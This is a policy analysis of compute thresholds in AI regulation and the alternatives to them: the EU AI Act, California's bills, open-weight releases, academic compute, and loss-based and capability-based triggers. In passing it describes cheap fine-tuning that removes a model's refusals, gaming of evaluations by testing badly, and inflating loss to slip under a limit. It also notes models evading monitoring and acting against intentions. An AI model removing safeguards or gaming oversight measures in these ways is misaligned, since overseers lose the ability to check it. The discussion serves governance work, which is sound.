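Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Most so-called open-source models are only open-weight, as The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* points out.

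### How far academic computing is from the thresholds

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. The typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. One of the most common chips was Nvidia's A100, with a peak speed of 310 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, four A100s perform about 3 × 10^20 operations in a week and would need about 640 years to reach 10^25.

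The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, so it may not represent the field well. Researchers have newer chips now, but chips ten times as fast would still need 64 years.

A few academic groups have far more computing power than the rest. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of natural language processing researchers in universities and industry, 15 respondents had access to 86 percent of the chips reported. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), Allen and Taufer found that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time in US national computing programs from 2014 to 2023. They also report that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia.

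The largest fully open models come from a few well-funded projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. Ai2 trained it in about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that Swiss universities trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips.

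| Training run | Operations | Times smaller than 10^25 | Times smaller than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s for a week | 3 × 10^20 | 33,000 | 330,000 |
| Sixteen A100s for a week | 1.2 × 10^21 | 8,300 | 83,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | 9 | 90 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 | 15 |

An ordinary academic project therefore uses at least 10,000 times less compute than the European threshold and 100,000 times less than the American one. Olmo 3 used about a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Many open models used even less. *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that 13 models with up to 8 billion parameters took between 1.8 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 operations to train. The largest of the five research models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, released on November 30, 2026, has 2.7 billion parameters. It would need more than 600 trillion training tokens to reach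 the European threshold of 10^25 operations, about 40 times as many as Apertus used.

Public money won't soon be enough for academic training runs above 10^26 operations. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* reports a combined award of $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build fully open models. Renting the compute for a single run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, nearly the whole award.

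The European threshold is much closer. Apertus used two thirds of 10^25 operations, and if operations per dollar double every two years, the same budget will buy enough compute to pass the threshold in a little over a year. Its developers could also pass it by training the same model on 23 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The claim that thresholds spare academic work holds for 10^26, but for 10^25 it already depends on what a handful of projects do next.

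### What the EU exempts

Universities can train and study a model privately without duties under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Publishing the model changes this, because the European Commission treats an upload to a public repository as placing the model on the market, even if the download is free. But the Act refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so a university that gives a model away might argue that the rules don't apply to it. The Commission says such cases need individual assessment, which leaves the university with some legal uncertainty.

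According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models may be exempt from three of the ordinary duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Apertus is evidence that a university project can meet these remaining duties. Its developers excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied those opt-outs to older copies of the web as well.

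To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model for free. A research-only licence does not qualify, so a cautious university that limits its model to researchers takes on more paperwork than one that lets everybody use it. The Commission does allow narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't discriminate.

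The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk category, normally at 10^25 operations. The provider must then meet the three duties it had been exempt from, plus all the systemic-risk duties. A modest increase in training could therefore greatly increase a small research group's obligations. A successor to Apertus would probably have a good case for an exception, but its developers would have the full duties while the Commission decided.

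The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10^24 operations, because of its advanced capabilities. Biology models need so little compute that this power may matter more to biology researchers than the compute threshold does.

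### Who is responsible for a modified model?

Most researchers who work with a large model modify someone else's. Suppose a laboratory downloads Llama 3.1 405B, the model with 3.8 × 10^25 training operations from earlier sections, and trains it on another 200 billion tokens to improve its command of a group of languages. A project for Southeast Asian languages used that many tokens on a smaller Llama model, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). The laboratory would use

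6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11) ≈ 4.9 × 10^23 operations

At $2 per H100 hour, this would cost about $675,000. The EU's limit for modifiers, a third of the original compute, is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations here. To reach that limit, the laboratory would have to train on 5.2 trillion tokens and spend almost $18 million.

An earlier draft of the guidelines set a far stricter limit of about 3 × 10^21 operations, regardless of the original model's size, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The table shows how both versions, and the limit in California's vetoed SB 1047, would apply to the laboratory.

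| Rule | Limit in operations | Laboratory's share of the limit | New responsibilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft (2025) | 3 × 10^21 | 16,000% | Yes |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4% | No |
| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15% | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25, and a cost above $10 million | 2% | No |

The draft would have made many ordinary research projects regulated providers, so the change after the public consultation removed a threat to open research. The table's last row overstates SB 1047's reach, because the bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to models the bill already covered, and Llama 3.1 405B was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

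Ai2 has done a project much like the one in the example. Ai2 (2025) reports that it used 256 chips to develop Tülu 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model, with its own fully open methods for the later stages of training. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would need almost four years to use a third of Llama's original training compute.

The Commission made the limit proportional because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. This is fair to people who modify models of different sizes, but it gives odd results for the largest models. Someone could use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a model originally trained with 10^26 without passing the limit, although a new model trained with that much compute would be well into the systemic-risk category.

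A more serious problem is that someone can make a model more dangerous with very little compute. Suppose a user fine-tunes the 405-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens to make it stop refusing harmful requests. That takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, which is about 1/500,000 of the limit. It would use 17 H100-hours, spread over several chips, and cost less than $50. The Commission calls the one-third rule "indicative", and its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It could therefore argue that removing the safeguards makes this user a provider, but it would first have to find out who the user is.

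SB 1047 put more of the responsibility on the original developer, who had to take reasonable care that a model's "derivatives" did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Pistillo and colleagues describe copies fine-tuned below the limit as derivatives. The text archived by AGORA is narrower and mentions only fine-tuned copies that cost more than $10 million to make. It seems to leave out the $50 modification, although the developer's tests would still have had to consider the risk of such changes. Companies considering an open release had reason to find this unclear.

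### Why an open release is different

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block customers, add safeguards and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this for copies of an openly released model on other people's machines. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after the release, the developer can take down the official download, but anyone who already has the weights can keep using and sharing them.

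The timing of disclosure matters more for open-weight models. California requires a transparency report when a model is released. If the model runs only on the company's servers, an official who reads something alarming in the report can still ask the company to withdraw it. The report comes too late for an open-weight model, whose weights are already public by then. Europe requires notice when a developer plans a large training run, which leaves time to discuss whether and how to publish the weights.

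The American revenue test also works badly for open releases, because companies earn little directly from models they give away. A well-funded laboratory with few sales could publish the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations after disclosing a few basic facts about it. California would not require the laboratory to publish a risk assessment first, even though the release is irreversible.

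Critics saw SB 1047's shutdown requirement as a threat to open release, but the final text covered only copies "controlled by" the developer, which excluded downloaded copies that the developer could not have switched off. CSIS counts the requirement among the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that none of the newer state bills include it. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a greater obstacle to open release, since the developer would have had to predict what strangers might do with the model.

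The European duties are harder to reconcile with openness because they last for the model's whole life, and the provider of an open model can't see most of what people do with it. The provider can keep testing its own copy, follow public reports of misuse and warn users, but it can't make them install a safer version. The duties to assess and reduce risk therefore matter most before release, and a provider that takes them seriously may decide to keep the weights private.

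### The case for open research

Defenders of open research fear that legal risk will lead companies to publish fewer large models. A company gains little direct income from publishing weights, so even a modest threat of fines could deter it. Academic researchers would then lose access to models they can't train themselves. They could study smaller models, but some abilities appear only in large ones, so the results might not carry over.

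Some of this work is hard to do well with access only through a company's servers. A researcher needs the weights, or unusually deep cooperation from the developer, to study a model's internal workings, retrain it or test how easily someone can remove its safeguards. The developer may also limit what outsiders can publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

Some research needs a model's training data as well as its weights. Ettinger and colleagues explain that many experiments with reinforcement learning start from open-weight models whose training data is secret. If the data already contained the test questions, rewarding a model for the wrong things can seem to work as well as rewarding correct answers. Ai2 published Olmo 3's data so that researchers could check for this. Companies usually keep their data private for reasons unrelated to compute thresholds, so removing the thresholds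 would not solve this problem.

Experiments by outside researchers can also correct a whole field's mistakes. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Researchers first credited its success largely to its training objective, but controlled experiments about three years later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Leaving the largest experiments to a few companies causes delays like this, but so far a shortage of chips and money explains the delays much better than regulation does.

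Pistillo and colleagues reply that compute thresholds let governments focus on potentially dangerous models without burdening universities and individual researchers. The figures for academic computing support this. Fully open models kept appearing after the European duties began in August 2025. Apertus came out in September, Olmo 3 followed in November, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) described another fully open model the following September. These releases show that the ordinary European rules did not stop small-scale open research. They don't show what happens above 10^25, because none of the models is known to have crossed that threshold.

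No developer seems to have publicly canceled an open release because its model crossed a compute threshold. There is also no well-documented case of an open-weight model causing harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic. The lack of documented harm offers limited reassurance, because the most capable models of 2026 are much stronger than the open models researchers have studied for years, and nobody can withdraw a model's weights after release.

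### What a domestic threshold can reach

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. *Buy versus Build an LLM* collected figures from developers' reports, and applying the standard formula to them gives the pretraining compute of several well-known models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Model (developer) | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
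| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, China) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V3 (DeepSeek, China) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu, China) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, China) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, United States) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

All four Chinese models fall below even the European threshold of 10^25, although they were among the best open models of their time. The totals leave out reinforcement learning and any computation used to generate synthetic data, but these would have to double or triple the totals to reach the threshold. So the threshold would not have burdened their developers, and an overseer relying on it would have had no warning about the models.

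The leading open models of 2026 may be larger. If a successor to Kimi K2 used about 3.4 times as much compute, it would pass 10^25 FLOP, and the AI Act's systemic-risk duties would apply to Moonshot as they do to an American company. The Commission could use its enforcement powers against Moonshot, but it could not recall copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU market when it releases a model. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission considers that company the model's provider. A startup could then become responsible for assessing the systemic risks of a model above 10^25 FLOP that it did not train. This closes a loophole, but it shifts the duties to companies that know less than the developer about how the model was made.

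California's SB 53 defines developers by what they have trained, wherever they are based. But the state would probably struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States, and the law gives it no power to stop Californians from downloading a foreign model.

Timing and training compute don't support thresholds as an explanation for China's lead in open-weight models so far, though critics could conclude that thresholds push open development abroad by burdening only domestic developers. Most of the best open-weight reasoning models were already Chinese by late 2025, before SB 53's main duties began, and an American company could have trained any of the four Chinese models in the table without crossing a threshold. OpenAI released an open-weight model of similar size, gpt-oss, which took 2.1 million H100 hours, or about 3 × 10^24 operations at 40 percent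 of peak speed.

The argument would become stronger if the United States lowered its threshold to 10^25 and the best open models exceeded it. American developers would then have duties that their Chinese competitors could largely ignore outside Europe. If those duties were only a report and a risk assessment, they would give developers little reason to stop publishing weights. A rule that delayed releases for months could have a much larger effect, and researchers who wanted a large open model would download a Chinese one.

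## What could replace or supplement a fixed compute line?

Lawmakers could keep training compute as the trigger and have the threshold adjust automatically, or use cheap tests to exempt most harmless models from the heavy duties. They could also base the duties on what a model can do, how much its developer spends, or how well the model predicts text. Most of these options improve on a fixed threshold in some way but give an overseer less notice or less to check.

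### A threshold that moves

A legislature could write a schedule of falling thresholds into the law instead of revisiting the number every few years. Suppose a state starts at 10^26 operations in 2027 and wants to keep covering models with the same abilities. If it assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^25 in 2028, 1.1 × 10^25 in 2029 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2030. If the true rate is sixfold, the 2030 threshold will be eight times too high, but that is still closer than a fixed threshold, which would be 216 times too high.

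With a schedule set in advance, developers can look up next year's threshold, so an overseer gets as much lead time as with a fixed threshold, and outsiders can check compliance just as easily. But the schedule would produce more false alarms. By 2030, for example, it would cover a new model the size of Apertus, the Swiss university project. A schedule also can't respond to bursts of progress like the one that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's 2026 loss figures.

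A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise instead, as Transformer suggests. Kumar and Manning considered tying it to the largest training run so far, but then one enormous run raises it for everyone. With their factor of ten, the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, so a run of 5 × 10^26 operations sets it at 5 × 10^25. When a company finishes a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold jumps to 3 × 10^26, which would have missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

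### Cheap tests above a low threshold

A law could set a low compute threshold and require only an inexpensive automated test of the models above it. Models that show worrying abilities would then get a full inspection. Heim and Koessler describe a compute filter followed by an inspection, and this test would add a step between the two. The EU already has a low threshold at 10^23 FLOP, but crossing it triggers paperwork, not tests for dangerous abilities.

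The invented example from earlier, with 1,000 models a year and ten dangerous ones, shows how much a cheap test could save. Assume the test costs $20,000, flags 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones, while a full inspection costs $2 million and makes no mistakes.

| Rule (invented example) | Cheap tests | Full inspections | Dangerous models caught, on average | Total cost |
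|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection above 10^26 | 0 | 6 | 4 | $12 million |
| Full inspection above 10^25 | 0 | 30 | 7 | $60 million |
| Cheap test above 10^24, then full inspection if flagged | 100 | 17 | 8.1 | $36 million |
| Cheap test for every model, then full inspection if flagged | 1,000 | 108 | 9 | $236 million |
| Full inspection for every model | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | $2 billion |

The two-stage rule, with cheap tests above 10^24, catches more dangerous models than full inspection above 10^25, for about 60 percent of the cost. The test has to flag at least 78 percent of the nine dangerous models above 10^24 to match the seven that the simpler rule catches. If it flags only 60 percent, the two-stage rule catches 5.4, so it saves money but misses more dangerous models than the simpler rule.

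Nobody knows how well a $20,000 test would work. A developer that wants to avoid a full inspection can test its model badly, such as by giving it no tools or too little time to reason, so an overseer would need to run the test or at least set the conditions. Test results also arrive later than a compute figure, but a regulator could keep most of the lead time by requiring developers to file a brief notice before training starts, which would be a small burden.

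### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold ties duties directly to what a model can do. Companies already use such thresholds in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with only basic technical training create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction.

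The Forum describes one way to test for this. Novices carry out a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. A good version needs many people. For the usual statistical standards, the number in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent, they need about 200 novices in each group. A rise from 10 to 15 percent takes about 700. At $1,000 a person, the smaller study would cost around $400,000 and the larger one $1.4 million, for one type of danger in one model.

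In principle, capability thresholds produce fewer errors than any other trigger, because they apply the same standard to a small biology tool and a large chatbot. But someone has to test every model to find out which ones the law covers.

Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who have both worked at OpenAI, argued about this in June 2026. Achiam rejected compute-based standards, and Shavit defended them as protection for small models. Shavit's point holds even if compute is a poor measure of danger. Under a compute threshold, the developer of a small model can confirm its exemption with a simple calculation, whereas a capability threshold alone would require it to pay for tests to show that it has no further obligations. Achiam's position is easier to defend for models near the frontier, which their developers test anyway.

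The US government has already responded to a model's abilities without using a compute threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider government review of the most capable systems before release. President Trump's June order set up only a voluntary program. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

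In the Mythos case, the government learned of the danger because the developer had looked for it and held the model back. A less careful company might have done neither, so a legal capability threshold would need outside testing. Legislators have found it hard to agree on requiring this. CSIS reports that New York's original RAISE bill required third-party evaluation, and that legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept a requirement for outside audits.

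### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of individual models, with duties for any developer whose yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, passed a set amount. They estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems at the time. Ball wrote the paper before joining the Trump administration's science office and later went to work for OpenAI, which the plan would cover.

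Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a company-wide law to the regulation of financial services and insurance, where risky products change too quickly for a regulator to write a rule for each one. Such a law could also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as the theft of secret training methods or sabotage by an employee. It could require anything from simple disclosure to strict controls, and they don't say which they prefer.

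Much of their case is that it will be hard to say what counts as training compute. If a run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does everything it computes for customers count as training? The most difficult example they give is automated research. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a much better design, and its developer uses it to train a new model below the threshold. The new model could be more dangerous than the one that helped create it and still fall outside the law. Regulators could answer these questions, but each state might answer differently, and developers would have a reason to look for the interpretation that suits them best.

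Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even frequent updates by a skilled agency would not solve the problem with a compute threshold, because training compute becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as developers get more from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

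A company-wide trigger would have put OpenAI's unreleased model under the law in July 2026 regardless of its training compute. It would have settled whether duties such as assessing the risk of internal use applied. It would not have made the attack on Hugging Face reportable, because that depended on how the law defined an incident.

The trigger also gives early warning, because an overseer knows which companies to watch before they plan their next training run. Accountants can check spending, but the law has to specify how to count it. Suppose a company buys chips for $4 billion and spreads the expense evenly over five years in its accounts. Depending on the method, its spending this year is $4 billion or $800 million, which could put it above or below a $1 billion cutoff.

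A spending test can miss small developers. A specialized biology model, for example, may cost so little that its developer would stay outside the law unless another rule covered it. The test would also miss most companies that copy an existing ability, because the price of reaching that ability falls even faster than the compute needed. If better algorithms cut the compute threefold a year and operations per dollar double every two years, the price falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Matching the result of a $1 billion training run would then cost about $13 million three years later. A spending test is still a good way to find the companies that reach a new ability first.

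### SB 27's spending test

California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026, combines a spending test with a compute threshold. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The spending includes compute and staff pay, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

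The bill is meant to slow AI development as well as inform the state. From April 2027, a covered company could use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research. After finishing a frontier model, it would also have to wait a set time before using that model to automate its own research. The bill leaves the percentage and the waiting time blank for now. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety.

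Covered companies would also have to publish reports on what their models can do, how they divide their compute, and how much AI speeds up their employees' work. These reports could give much better warning than a training-compute total, because they would show whether a company was close to automating its research. But independent checks on the reports would not begin until October 2028, and the state would have no power to audit companies itself before then.

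Lifland and colleagues worry most about the bill's compute threshold. The limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They think algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below the threshold can probably already beat the larger, older models a company would be allowed to use after a delay of several months.

That may be too strong. If efficiency grows threefold to sixfold a year, six months of progress cuts the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. A new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would then match a six-month-old model trained with about 2 × 10^25, but not one trained with 10^26. The gap could close faster if the company trains the small model on a larger one's answers. Either way, the exemption will become more useful to companies every year. The spending test has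 a similar weakness, since it counts only research on models above 10^25.

Companies could also choose a flattering way to measure their compute. SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer pick its own method. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half for serving customers, and the chips serving customers perform twice as many operations an hour because they use less precise numbers. Research would then take up 50 percent of its chip-hours but only 33 percent of its operations.

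*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes stricter record-keeping. Every company would log the chips, time and data each job used, separate research that improves capabilities from everything else, and publish the totals every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. Even the basic version would cost far more to run than a single count of compute at the end of training, and the auditors would need to see some of a company's most valuable secrets.

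Mowshowitz also supports SB 27, but writes that a year ago he would not have, because he would have worried that its powers would be used poorly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves. A reader who doubts that has less reason to accept a bill that would deliberately hold back companies' research even when no model had failed a safety test.

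### The White House accord

The simplest way to choose companies is by name. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

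The accord has no legal force (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" and says that federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the terms as "police yourselves."

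The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If the companies keep these promises, all six will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. But the auditors may report only to the company that hired them, and there is no fine for missing a deadline, though it would embarrass the company.

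A voluntary list of named companies avoids disputes about operations or accounting and exempts every small developer. But it leaves out everyone who hasn't signed, including Chinese developers and any new laboratory. Companies that take risks lightly are also less likely to volunteer, so coverage is weakest among the developers where it matters most.

All frontier developers could be required to join a self-regulatory organization and follow its rules. Lawfare describes a version, under active consideration in the executive branch, in which the organization could enforce its rules directly and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. The industry's expertise would help with technical rules, but critics fear that companies would capture the organization. The law would still have to define a frontier developer by compute, spending or some other measure.

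### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different measure of the models themselves. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

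where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. The article reports that GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private sample of code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further major abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

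Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds better algorithms. If the limit were a loss of 0.76, a company that got there with a tenth of the usual operations would still reach it. Loss also gives some lead time, because developers can forecast a model's final loss from smaller runs and track it throughout pretraining.

In his December reply, Anthropic's Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table adds o3 to the figures from oaoage given earlier and shows what a loss limit of 0.90 would have done.

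| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | Under a loss limit of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. A lower limit would not have fixed this, because any limit strict enough to stop o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5.

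Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

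Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of manipulation. A developer could build a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, which would make its loss on ordinary text infinite. An auditor would notice this at once, but a milder version might pass. If 1 percent of the tokens in the test contained some unusual feature, and the model gave each of them a probability of one in a million, those tokens alone would add about 0.14 to the average loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then appear to have a loss of about 0.9, close to GPT-4.

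To catch such tricks, auditors would need access to the training code and data. They might also train the model briefly to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. Even honest scores are hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies break text into tokens differently and train on different data, which changes their scores. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the two curves fall. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove much of the remaining difference, as long as no company trained on the test text.

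Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep improving their algorithms while they stay below a limit. If somebody then lifted or broke the limit, or stole the new methods, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help somewhat, though less than other ways of slowing development, such as limiting the share of compute used for research.

These objections are strongest against a limit that stops development. If a low loss only triggered an inspection, companies would have less reason to distort their training to avoid it, and a regulator could also inspect models that had been through a lot of reinforcement learning. A loss trigger would still need a number, and Pachocki acknowledges that loss is detached from tests a company can act on, so a figure such as 0.75 would be about as arbitrary as 10^26.

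### A broad capability index

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index like the one Ho and colleagues built can measure overall capability. Epoch AI and Anthropic both use a method from educational testing called item response theory, which places models and tests on the same scale. In its simplest form,

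expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half of it right. If a is 0.1 and the model is ten points above the test, it gets 73 percent. As the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, analysts can estimate a model's place on the scale from any subset of the tests. They can therefore replace a benchmark that has become too easy without starting again.

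An index would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, which a loss limit could not do. But an overseer gets the score only after most of the training is done, and the score is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a plausible range from 151.5 to 158.4. With a legal threshold of 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above it.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking a company's own figure. According to *Epoch AI*, a companion page to the notes, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index and added its own tests, most of them private, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Private tests are more informative because they are harder to train for, but they are also harder for outsiders to verify. A government could keep and run its own secret tests, but it would need to maintain a skilled testing staff.

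An average score can also hide a specific danger. A model that designs toxic molecules may score very low because it fails every test of law, history and programming. A broad index would work better as a backup for finding general-purpose models that a compute threshold missed than as the only trigger.

### How the options compare

The ratings in the table are judgments. Those for lead time assume that the law requires notice as early as the trigger allows.

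| Option | Lead time | Missed models | False alarms | Cost | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Long, from the training plan | More each year as algorithms improve | More each year as compute gets cheaper | Low for light duties | Fairly easy |
| Compute threshold that falls on a schedule | Long | Fewer than with a fixed threshold | Many more over time | Rises as smaller developers come in | Fairly easy |
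| Compute threshold that follows the largest runs | Long, if the largest run is public | Efficient frontier models and cheap copies | Few | Low and fairly steady | Harder, because rivals' totals may be secret |
| Low compute threshold with cheap tests | Long for the notice, short for the results | Depends on the quality of the cheap test | Few full inspections | Low for most developers | Needs access to the model |
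| Capability threshold | Short, once a model is partly trained | Few if the tests are good | Few | High, because every model needs testing | Hard |
| Company spending | Long, before any particular run | Small developers and cheap copies | Harmless models at large companies | Falls on companies that can pay | Possible through audited accounts |
| SB 27 | Long | Small developers, and research using models below 10^25 | Harmless research at large companies | High, because it limits research | Weak until October 2028 |
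| White House accord | Depends on what auditors pass on | Every developer that hasn't signed | Few | Moderate, for six companies | Outside auditors, with no legal force |
| Pretraining loss | Medium, from forecasts and during training | Gains from reinforcement learning, and specialized tools | Models that predict well but do little harm | Low to measure, higher to audit | Needs a shared test set and access to the training code |
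| Broad capability index | Short, near the end of training | Models with one narrow, dangerous ability | Capable models without dangerous abilities | Moderate | Hard if the tests are private |
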